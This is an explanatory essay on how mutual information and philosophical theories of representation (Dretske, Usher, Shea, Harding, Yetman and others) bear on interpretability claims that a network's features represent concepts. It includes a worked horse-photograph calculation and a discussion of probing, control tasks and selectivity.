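# How information-theoretic measures link the internal features of neural networks to the concepts they represent

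## Features, concepts and mutual information

"This feature represents horses" is a typical claim in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Training, rather than a programmer, determines the steps by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and the finished network's parts have no labels. Researchers add labels afterwards, often by observing which inputs activate which parts, but it is not obvious what makes a label such as "horse" right or wrong.

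One proposal comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Roughly, a feature represents horses if knowing the feature's activation greatly reduces uncertainty about whether the picture contains a horse. The proposal is exact, since anyone with a set of labelled photographs can calculate how much uncertainty a feature removes. It is harder to decide whether that amount is what "represents" should mean, and the first difficulty is defining "feature".

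### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the thing that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what it represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the streets are the content. In the horse case, the vehicle is a number inside the network that varies from picture to picture, and the content, if the claim is true, is horses.

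In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues recommend this distinction to interpretability researchers, who use "feature" for both sides of it. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network. They also describe neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which places features in the picture. In a 2022 paper, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but they also use it for a curve detector inside a vision model.

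The distinction between the two usages matters because they lead to different research. Whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content. A researcher can also ask whether the model represents things with single neurons or with patterns spread over many. That question is about vehicles, and answering it may not settle the question about content.

From here on, a *feature* is any measurable part of a network's activity, and a *concept* is what people say the feature represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature more strictly, as a structure in the network's activity that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. The looser definition leaves open whether a given feature represents anything, which the stricter one settles by definition. The survey defines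 a concept broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. In practice, the measures below cover only concepts that people can recognise, because somebody has to label the inputs.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder units

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and transforms it into a new list. The numbers the layers produce for a given input are its *activations*. They change with the input, while the weights learned in training stay fixed.

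The simplest feature is a *neuron*, a single unit in a layer, whose activation is one number. A *direction* combines the neurons in a layer into a weighted sum of their activations, with a fixed coefficient for each neuron. The name comes from picturing a layer of, say, 4,000 numbers as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction also yields one number per input, so it can be used in the same way as a neuron. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists both among what researchers call features, along with the nodes of circuits, which are subnetworks that account for some behaviour. It attributes the loose terminology to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

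Researchers first looked for features in individual neurons, but many gave up because a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated things, a property called *polysemanticity*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it spreads them over many overlapping directions.

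Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to separate such directions. It is a second, smaller model trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder converts one layer's activations into values for a much larger set of units, and its decoder approximates the original activations by adding up one direction per unit, each scaled by that unit's value. Training penalises both poor reconstructions and high unit values, so most units are zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each of the few active units matches a single concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to about 34 million units on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations,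 so the units may fail to capture up to 35% of it.

Some recent work has returned to individual neurons as the unit of analysis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined a large language model and found that most neurons have either one computational role or one that far outweighs the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. So researchers have not settled which internal units to treat as carrying concepts. Mutual information can be computed for any of these units, since it requires only a quantity that varies from input to input.

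### Entropy and mutual information

Let the concept Z be 1 if a photograph shows a horse and 0 otherwise. Let the feature F be 1 if it fires, meaning that its activation passes some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Real activations are graded. Reducing them to 0 or 1 makes the arithmetic easy to follow, and it can lose information but never add any.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a variable. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a certain outcome has none and a fair coin's heads has 1 bit. Entropy averages the surprise over all the outcomes:

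H(Z) = Σ p(z) × log₂(1/p(z))

For a yes-or-no variable it runs from 0 bits, when the answer never changes, up to 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely.

*Conditional entropy*, H(Z|F), is the uncertainty about Z that remains once F is known. To compute it, we split the photographs into those where the feature fired and those where it did not, calculate the entropy of Z within each group, and average the two entropies, weighting each by its group's share of the photographs.

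*Mutual information* is the difference:

I(Z;F) = H(Z) − H(Z|F)

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates mutual information with smoke and fire. Learning that there is smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is fire, and the mutual information is the size of that reduction, averaged over occasions with and without smoke. If the two variables are independent, learning one doesn't reduce uncertainty about the other, and the mutual information is zero. It cannot exceed H(Z), because a feature cannot remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with.

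Mutual information is also symmetric, since H(F) − H(F|Z) always equals H(Z) − H(Z|F). Horses therefore carry as much information about the feature as the feature carries about horses. Representation is asymmetric, because the feature may represent horses without being represented by them. Yetman notes that the symmetry would be a problem if representation consisted only of carrying information, and avoids the problem by adding further conditions.

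### A thousand photographs

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show horses. The feature fires on 90 of these 100 and on 45 of the other 900.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No horse | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Before anyone looks at the feature, the chance of a horse is 0.1:

H(Z) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

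Now take the 135 photographs on which the feature fires. Two thirds of them (90) show horses, so this pile is still rather uncertain:

H(Z|F=1) = 2/3 × log₂(3/2) + 1/3 × log₂(3) = 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits

Among the 865 photographs on which the feature is silent only 10 show horses, a proportion of about 0.0116:

H(Z|F=0) = 0.0116 × log₂(1/0.0116) + 0.9884 × log₂(1/0.9884) = 0.074 + 0.017 = 0.091 bits

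Weighting the piles by size gives the uncertainty that is left:

H(Z|F) = 0.135 × 0.918 + 0.865 × 0.091 = 0.124 + 0.079 = 0.203 bits

I(Z;F) = 0.469 − 0.203 = 0.266 bits

Dividing this by H(Z) gives 0.266 / 0.469, or about 0.57, so the feature removes about 57% of the uncertainty about horses. Researchers often do this to compare common concepts with rare ones. *AlignSAE* (2025), for instance, takes the two units with the most mutual information about a concept and divides the difference in their mutual information by the concept's entropy.

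The feature gets 945 photographs out of 1,000 right but scores only 57% because mutual information, unlike accuracy, gives no credit for horses being rare. A rule that always outputs "no horse" gets 900 right, yet it carries no information because its output never varies.

The calculation can also start with the feature's entropy. The feature fires on 13.5% of the photographs, so H(F) is 0.571 bits. Knowing the label leaves 0.305 bits of uncertainty about whether the feature fires, and the difference is again 0.266 bits. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) uses this form on spiking networks, whose neurons either fire or do not, like the feature here, to measure how much knowing an image's true class reduces uncertainty about whether a given neuron fires.

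All of these figures belong to the feature *and* the photographs together. Keep the feature as it is, firing on 90% of horses and 5% of everything else, and change only the mix:

| Share of photographs with horses | H(Z), bits | Mutual information, bits | Share of uncertainty removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.620 | 62% |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.266 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.033 | 41% |

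The network is the same in every row. In a collection made up entirely of horses, H(Z) is zero, so no feature can carry any information about horses, however well it detects them. Dividing by H(Z) reduces the effect of the mix but doesn't remove it. A statement that a feature carries a certain number of bits about a concept is therefore incomplete unless it names the collection of inputs. Some researchers fix the mix by design. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) measures how much the firing of a sparse autoencoder unit reveals about which of two datasets an input came from, and gives the datasets equal probability, so that the initial uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. This makes units comparable with one another, though it doesn't establish that a 50–50 mix is the correct choice.

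### Correlation as a starting point

Philosophers used statistical dependence to explain representation well before interpretability researchers did. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an alignment researcher, recounts this history. Materialist philosophers wanted to show that a purely physical thing, such as a brain state, could be about something else, without assuming an inner reader who already understood what the state meant. Statistical dependence seemed like the right starting point because it doesn't require an interpreter. For example, smoke accompanies fire whether or not anyone infers one from the other. Fred Dretske was the best-known proponent of such accounts.

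Interpretability researchers start without knowing which concepts a network's features represent, but they can easily run many inputs and record the activations. They can then estimate the mutual information between a feature and a concept by counting how often their values occur together. Mutual information can detect relationships that the ordinary correlation coefficient misses, because correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. For example, a feature that responds to medium-sized horses but not to very small or very large ones could have zero correlation with size and still carry plenty of information about it.

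The horse example is easy partly because the whole table is filled in. Templeton and colleagues checked specificity, or whether the concept is present when a feature is active, by having another model rate about a thousand activating passages for each of several features. (In the horse table, the comparable figure is 90 out of 135.) They had more difficulty with sensitivity, or whether the feature is active when the concept is present (90 out of 100 in the table), because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. A whole layer is harder to measure than a single unit because it contains thousands of graded numbers, and the same combination of values may never occur twice, so counting doesn't work. This raises the question of whether mutual information can be measured in a real network or only approximated.

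A feature might carry 0.266 bits of information about horses even if the rest of the network does not use that information. Barez and colleagues note that information-theoretic quantities do not directly establish causal mechanisms. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses the information. Templeton and colleagues did so with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which a table of counts could not have predicted.

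Even if the network uses this information, it may not determine what the feature represents. The feature's responses to the 45 photographs without horses could be mistakes by a horse feature, or correct responses by a feature for something broader that includes horses. The mutual information with "horse" is 0.266 bits in both cases. The problem is worse for Santa Claus, because a variable for whether he is really present is always zero, so it has no entropy and its mutual information with any feature is zero.

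## Definitions of representation that start from information

The horse feature carries 0.266 bits of information about horses. Whether it therefore represents horses depends on the definition of representation. Philosophers have proposed several definitions that start from information, but they disagree about how strong the statistical link must be and whether the system must also use the information.

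### Certainty

Dretske set the strictest standard in the 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. A signal r carries the information that s is F only if the probability that s is F, given r and what the receiver already knows (k), is exactly 1. The probability given k alone must be less than 1, or the signal would add nothing. Dretske's summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), explains k with a chess example. Learning that a knight is not on a particular square doesn't normally reveal where it is, but it does to someone who already knows that the knight must be on either that square or one other.

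By this standard, the horse feature carries no information about whether there is a horse. When it fires, there is a horse only about two thirds of the time, and even when it doesn't fire, the probability that there is no horse is only about 99%.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 because a lower threshold causes problems. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a photograph shows a horse (probability 0.91) and the information that it shows a field (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it shows both, because the probability of both could be below 0.9. A lower threshold would also violate what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that a copy of a copy should carry whatever information the original carried. If each link in a two-link chain holds with probability 0.91, the probability across the whole chain can drop to about 0.83. Any cut-off below 1 also looks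 arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information that it is.

The link must also be lawful. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of the room it is in but not the room next door, even if both happen to be equally warm, because the reading would stay the same if the room next door cooled down. Mutual information calculated from a fixed set of photographs can be just as high for a coincidence in those photographs as for a lawful link.

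Dretske's definition requires certainty, so information can never be false. If a signal carries the information that there is a horse, then there is a horse. Representations can be false, so Dretske needed more than information to define belief. He proposed that during learning, a structure in the brain acquires the role of carrying some piece of information, and that later instances of the structure that fail in this role are false beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which learning ends.

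Certainty is also rare in practice. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, considered the requirement of certainty a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, illustrates the problem with a doorbell. Children sometimes ring and run away, so a ringing bell doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door.

### Any dependence at all

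Scarantino drops the requirement of certainty. A signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state of affairs, in either direction, relative to some background data. The amount is:

log₂( p(s|r) / p(s) )

When the horse feature fires, the probability of a horse rises from 0.1 to 0.667, a change of about 2.74 bits. When it does not fire, the probability falls to 0.0116, a change of about −3.11 bits. Mutual information is the average of these values over every combination of feature state and label, weighted by how often each combination occurs. Scarantino offers this as an account of the information in signals such as alarm calls, not as a definition of representation.

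In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". In the least restrictive sense, which is fairly common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence isn't spurious. They point out that a person's heart rate then represents how excited the person is. Green leaves would likewise represent past sunlight.

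A second problem is that mutual information is symmetric. If 0.266 bits of it were enough for representation, the world would represent the network as much as the network represents the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes this problem for older accounts based on resemblance. Restricting the definition to internal states blocks this result, but only by stipulation, and two features inside one network that carry information about each other would still count as representing each other.

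The number of bits also doesn't depend on whether a feature fires when the concept is present or when it is absent. A feature that fires on only 10 of the 100 horses and on 855 of the 900 other photographs also carries 0.266 bits about horses, because swapping "fires" and "silent" doesn't change the result. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about people wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. The wearers' visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, yet they reach to the wrong side. Statistical dependence alone gives no reason to call this a misrepresentation.

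### The strongest dependence

Another group of definitions replaces certainty with a competition. A state represents whatever it depends on most strongly, even if the dependence is imperfect. Marius Usher proposed one in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give the formula. An internal state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if, for every j other than i:

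P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ)

P(Sᵢ|Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ|Rⱼ)

The top line compares objects. Dogs must be more likely to set off the "dog" state than wolves or fat cats are. The bottom line compares internal states. A "mammal" state may also respond to dogs, but a dog is more likely to be present when the "dog" state is active than when the "mammal" state is, so the "mammal" state doesn't represent dogs.

Both lines are simplified comparisons of Scarantino's single-signal measure. They allow for error, because a wolf can occasionally set off the "dog" state without becoming part of what the state represents. They even allow for a state that is usually wrong. Suppose an animal is in danger on 1% of occasions, and its alarm state activates on 95% of the dangerous occasions and 10% of the safe ones. More than nine in ten alarms are then false, but the state can still represent danger because danger is much more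 likely than safety to activate it.

The formula alone doesn't solve the symmetry problem. Exchanging R and S throughout gives the same two inequalities in the opposite order, so dogs would represent the "dog" state whenever the state represented dogs. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, treats causation as necessary but not sufficient for representation. This further requirement supplies a direction, because dogs cause the state and not the other way around.

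*Neurosemantics and categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) defines a vehicle's referent as the set of causes on which the vehicle depends most strongly across all stimulus conditions, excluding anything inside the system. Restricting the referent to causes rules out accidental matches. For example, a clock in one city may strike twelve whenever Eliasmith goes to lunch in another, but neither event represents the other. In Eliasmith's account, this rule determines only the referent. The vehicle's content, meaning the properties it ascribes to the referent, depends on how the nervous system decodes the vehicle's activity.

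Eliasmith excludes causes inside the system because otherwise a feature would nearly always count as representing another part of the system. In a network without randomness, the activations of one layer determine those of the next, so in the horse example, knowing the previous layer's activations would remove all 0.571 bits of uncertainty about whether the horse feature fires. Knowing whether there is a horse removes only 0.266 bits.

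Eliasmith's exclusion still doesn't rule out the exact pattern of pixels, which also determines whether the feature fires but comes from outside the network. Artiga and Sebastián raise this problem for a brain area that responds to faces. Its activity probably depends at least as strongly on things that look like faces as on faces, so the definition would make "face-looking thing" the content. They also object that the exclusion rules out too much, since some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

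One of Artiga and Sebastián's objections to Usher's formula involves mimicry. Some harmless droneflies look like honeybees, and a predator may avoid both. If droneflies set off the predator's "bee" state as often as bees do, the state fails the comparison of objects, so by the formula it doesn't represent bees. Yet the predator's avoidance makes sense only if the state means something like "bee". They also object that someone could change what a state represents by killing some of the bees. This objection is weaker against the comparison of objects, because how often a bee sets off the state doesn't depend on the number of bees.

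A winner-takes-all rule also has trouble with ties and near-ties. If two features both responded to horses and one was a slightly better sign of a horse, only that one could represent horses. Artiga and Sebastián think brains contain many such duplicates, for example when sight and hearing track the same moving object. Weissglass (2020) offers a later information-theoretic account of content in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, but any such account faces a more general difficulty. A rule for choosing what a state represents presupposes that the state represents something. Heart rate presumably depends on one thing more strongly than on anything else, but that doesn't make it a representation.

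### Information that a system uses

Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, varitel semantics, also requires the correlation to be exploitable, meaning that the system can act on it, and to help explain how the system succeeds at a task. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* summarises a task in this sense as a fairly robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. For instance, training could stabilise an image classifier's tendency to label horses correctly, and a feature's information about horses might help to explain why the classifier gets the labels right.

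This condition rules out the heart-rate case, provided that using information means more than having effects. A faster heartbeat moves more blood whatever its cause. If part of the brain gauged excitement from the heartbeat and the animal acted on the result, heart rate would count as a representation, which seems right. In the horse case, the condition also implies that the feature represents horses and not the reverse, because the network, unlike the horses, can use the information that connects them.

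Harding adapts these ideas to language models. The setting has two parts. An upstream part of the model turns each input s into a list of activations h(s), and a downstream part turns those activations into an output. A task D is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. The vehicle is the whole pattern h(D), one list of activations for each input. This pattern represents a property Z if it meets three criteria:

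- Information: the pattern bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on some input in D to misrepresent Z.

Harding's example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. For this to be true, the activations must carry information about parts of speech, and the model must use that information to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the word, which for Harding means leading the downstream part of the model to treat the word as having a label it lacks. Researchers can test Use by removing the information and Misrepresentation by altering it, and observing the model's behavior in each case.

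Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. Harding adds in a footnote that language researchers can, crudely, treat them as necessary and sufficient in many experiments.

Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient, and leaves open whether they are necessary. An internal state R of a system S represents z if:

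- Information: R carries information about z, so their mutual information is above zero.
- Exploitability: S can exploit that information.
- Behavior: exploiting it enables robust behaviour by S that relates to z.
- Role: R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

Someone who uses a map of Toronto to navigate exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt it, as when a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. Because representation requires a mechanistic role, the map doesn't represent everything it carries information about. For example, it carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but that ink normally has nothing to do with a traveller's behaviour.

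Conditions on use do less to settle which of two features in one network represents the other. An early feature that helps to cause a later one carries information about it, and both may affect the output. Requiring the thing represented to be the cause would settle the direction, but it would also exclude some cases that researchers interpret as representation. For example, Baker and colleagues discuss brain cells in mice whose activity some researchers interpret as representing imagined paths through a maze, and a path that the mouse has never taken cannot have caused that activity.

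### Tasks and mistakes

Harding and Yetman agree on most of this, but Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. For example, the criteria can support the claim that a model represents parts of speech when it judges grammar, but that claim doesn't extend to translation. Yetman considers this too narrow for a general account. A person with a map of Toronto can get between any two points in the city, and having the map should help explain all of these journeys.

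A definition that leaves out the task is still relative to the collection of inputs, because mutual information depends on which inputs are included. Yetman's condition is less sensitive to the mix of inputs than the number of bits is, since the horse feature's information stays above zero whether horses are common or rare. But a different set of other animals might activate the feature as often as horses do, and the information would then fall to zero. Yetman's kind of claim therefore needs evidence from several sets of inputs, while one set can provide evidence for Harding's.

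The other disagreement is about whether a definition should require the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding, like Shea, holds that representations explain a system's successes and misrepresentations explain many of its failures. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone. A traveller who confuses north and south when reading an accurate map will reliably get lost, while a map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still serve a driver who stays on them.

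These examples count against a simple link between accuracy and success. They count less against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible, and Harding accepts that misrepresentation doesn't always make performance worse. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, also treats the possibility of error as a core mark of the richer kind of representation that theories of cognition try to explain. Yetman's conditions don't require that error be possible. They are sufficient conditions, so a feature that meets them both for "horse" and for "horse or donkey" represents both, and they give no way to decide whether its response to a donkey is a mistake. Harding's definition requires that question to have an answer, although the possibility of error doesn't determine the answer by itself.

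### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort the many uses of "representation" into three levels, according to what a researcher requires of an internal state.

| Level | Requirement | What it can answer | What it cannot answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Information | The state depends statistically on something | Whether the state carries information about that thing | Which of several correlated things is the content, and when the state is in error |
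| 2. Usable | The information is relevant to a goal, in a format that a system could use, or both | How the system could perform a task, and what errors it could make | Whether the system uses the information, and which task or decoder is the right one to assume |
| 3. Used | The state has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour | Which states contribute to a particular success or failure | The exact content or format, without further assumptions |

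The retina illustrates the difference between information and usable information. Its signals carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple decoder can't extract it, and later stages of vision turn it into a more accessible format. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difference between usable and used information with a task in which people judge the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Many parts of the nervous system may carry usable information about the movement of single dots or clusters, while only some of them contribute to the judgement.

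Error first becomes possible at Level 2. People sometimes see electrical outlets as faces. If a brain area responded to both in the same way, Level 1 would describe it as representing "face or outlet". At Level 2, a researcher who assumes that the area's task is to find other people can call its response to an outlet a misrepresentation. This judgment depends on the assumed task, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a dispute about what the task is. At Level 3, a researcher can trace a particular mistake to the state that caused it, such as when a hand closes on empty air because of a state that normally occurs when a solid object is present.

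Usher's definition is more selective than Level 1 but still concerns how a state arises and what it correlates with, while Shea, Harding and Yetman all require something from Level 3. Baker and colleagues don't consider Level 3 better than the other levels. Level 3 misses a foreign phrase that someone has memorised without understanding, because the phrase may not affect their behaviour until they learn the language. Evidence that a state is used can also fail to settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain guides its strikes at prey, but they still debate whether activity there represents food or small moving objects.

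At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark on a chart the level at which they think and the level at which they publish. Some visitors marked a higher level for thinking than for publishing, and none marked the reverse. The poll was informal and the sample was small, but the result is consistent with how much easier it is to record a correlation than to show that a system depends on it.

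### Defining representation by readout

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines representation by what someone can recover from a state, regardless of what caused that state. In this definition, a readout procedure π takes a pattern of activity h and returns a signal, such as the name of an object. The pattern h represents s if and only if π(h) = s, and it misrepresents the input if π(h) differs from the input's true signal.

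Suppose a person sees a rope and reports a snake. If a state represents whatever caused it, the activity in the person's visual cortex represents a rope, and there is no misrepresentation. If the readout is the person's report, the activity misrepresents the rope as a snake. Similarly, a decoder trained on a waking brain may output "dog" during sleep, and the sleeping brain's activity then represents a dog although no dog caused it. Onoo and colleagues say that this isn't strictly a misrepresentation. It would count as one under their definition, however, because they set the true signal during sleep to "no stimulus", which differs from "dog".

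On this view, many patterns of activity can represent the same thing, and Onoo and colleagues measured how much those patterns can differ. They added noise to a network's activations on an image, then searched for an input whose activations came closest to the noisy ones, measuring distance as 1 minus the correlation. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could recover the image to within a distance of 0.1 even after moving the activations by 0.7. The details of an image therefore survive large changes to the activations. However, the result is at Level 2 because the researchers perform the search, not VGG19.

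The definition depends heavily on the choice of readout. To exclude trivial cases, Onoo and colleagues require the network and readout to be able to tell signals apart, but a readout meets this requirement if it is correct on just two inputs whose true signals differ. For example, a feature might fire on half of all horse photographs and half of all other photographs, with a readout that returns "horse" when the feature fires and "not horse" otherwise. This readout is right about some horses and some non-horses, so it meets the requirement. Under the definition, the feature therefore represents a horse each time it fires, even though its mutual information with "horse" is zero.

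## Estimating mutual information with probes

To apply a definition like Harding's, researchers have to measure the information in whole lists of activations. Counting was enough for the horse feature, but it does not work for these lists.

Suppose a layer has 4,000 activations. Each of the thousand photographs will almost certainly produce a different list of activations, so the table needs a thousand columns with one photograph in each. There is no uncertainty about the label within a column, so H(Z|R), where R is the layer's whole list of activations, is zero, and the mutual information comes out as 0.469 bits, the highest value possible. Shuffling the labels at random would give the same result.

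Rounding the activations hardly helps, because 100 neurons recorded only as high or low already have about 10³⁰ possible patterns. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives the general rule that an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)ᴷ samples, where A is the width of the range of each number, a is the size of the finest details in the probability distribution, and K is the total number of dimensions. Traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

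### The probe bound

Researchers get around this with a *probe*, a separate model trained to predict a concept's label from the activations. Given activations r, the probe assigns a probability q(z|r) to each label z. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) treats probing as a way of estimating mutual information.

The probe's *cross-entropy* is its average surprise at the true labels:

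H_q(Z|R) = average of log₂(1/q(z|r))

A probe with the true probabilities p(z|r) would have a cross-entropy of exactly H(Z|R). Any other probe has an excess:

H_q(Z|R) − H(Z|R) = average of log₂(p(z|r)/q(z|r))

This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, averaged over activations. It is never negative. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, and setting x = q/p gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0. Turning the fraction over reverses the sign. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Z|R), and so:

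I(Z;R) = H(Z) − H(Z|R) ≥ H(Z) − H_q(Z|R)

The horse feature can stand in for a layer because its true probabilities are known. The chance of a horse is 0.667 when it fires and 0.012 when it doesn't. A probe that assigns 0.9 and 0.05 instead has a cross-entropy of 0.270 bits. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information of 0.469 − 0.270 = 0.199 bits, which is 0.067 bits below the actual 0.266. An overconfident probe that assigned 0.999 whenever the feature fired, and the right probability otherwise, would still label 945 photographs correctly, but its bound would be −0.058 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so this negative bound reflects only the probe's poor calibration.

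A researcher runs labelled inputs through the network and records the activations. The examples are then divided into three sets: one for training several probes, one for choosing among them, and one for measuring the chosen probe's cross-entropy loss. The last set must be separate because a large probe can memorise its training examples and reach a loss near zero on them. To estimate the mutual information, the researcher estimates the label entropy H(Z) from the label frequencies and subtracts the loss.

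Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, carry about parts of speech. They used English text in which people had labeled each word's part of speech, trained 50 probes of varying size on about 204,000 words, and tested the best one on about 25,000 others. The labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carried at least 3.38 bits of information about the labels, or 94% of the total. This lower bound is subject to sampling error, because a probe's loss on a finite test set can be low by chance. The risk is greater with small test sets, such as the one for Marathi, which had just 412 words.

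A low loss doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds, which is why Harding treats Use as a separate criterion.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The bound seems to imply that researchers should use the best probe they can train, whatever its size, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound. Before Pimentel and colleagues made this argument, many researchers preferred simple probes because they worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself and make the network look more sophisticated than it was.

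Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the problem. In a *control task*, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. For example, every occurrence of "love" might count as an adverb. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model whose activations for a word depend on the sentence around it:

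| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorising words. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by randomly switching off units during training, did little to prevent such memorisation.

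ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut for predicting part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Selecting probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since much of knowing a language is remembering words. They also reject the distinction between a layer that encodes grammar and a probe that has learned the task, because they consider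 learning the task from the activations to be the same as finding the information in them.

The two sides even disagree about what individual mistakes show. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe often mislabelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns. They suspected that it was combining the plural ending with proper-noun status, and so represented ELMo less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so researchers using the simpler one will misread the activations more often.

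Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by rearranging the formula for the bound:

loss = H(Z) − I(Z;R) + KL divergence

A probe's loss can be low because the activations are rich in information or because the probe fits them well. This matters when comparing two layers, because the one with the lower loss may just be easier to fit. The bound still holds, because even a perfect fit only brings the KL divergence down to zero. No probe, however large, can push the estimate above the true mutual information, except by luck on the test set. Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right about how to estimate the number of bits. Hewitt and Liang were asking a different question, which was whether the network had computed the part of speech or had only stored the word's identity. The bound doesn't separate these two cases, because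 a word's identity carries information about its part of speech, and the bound counts that information too.

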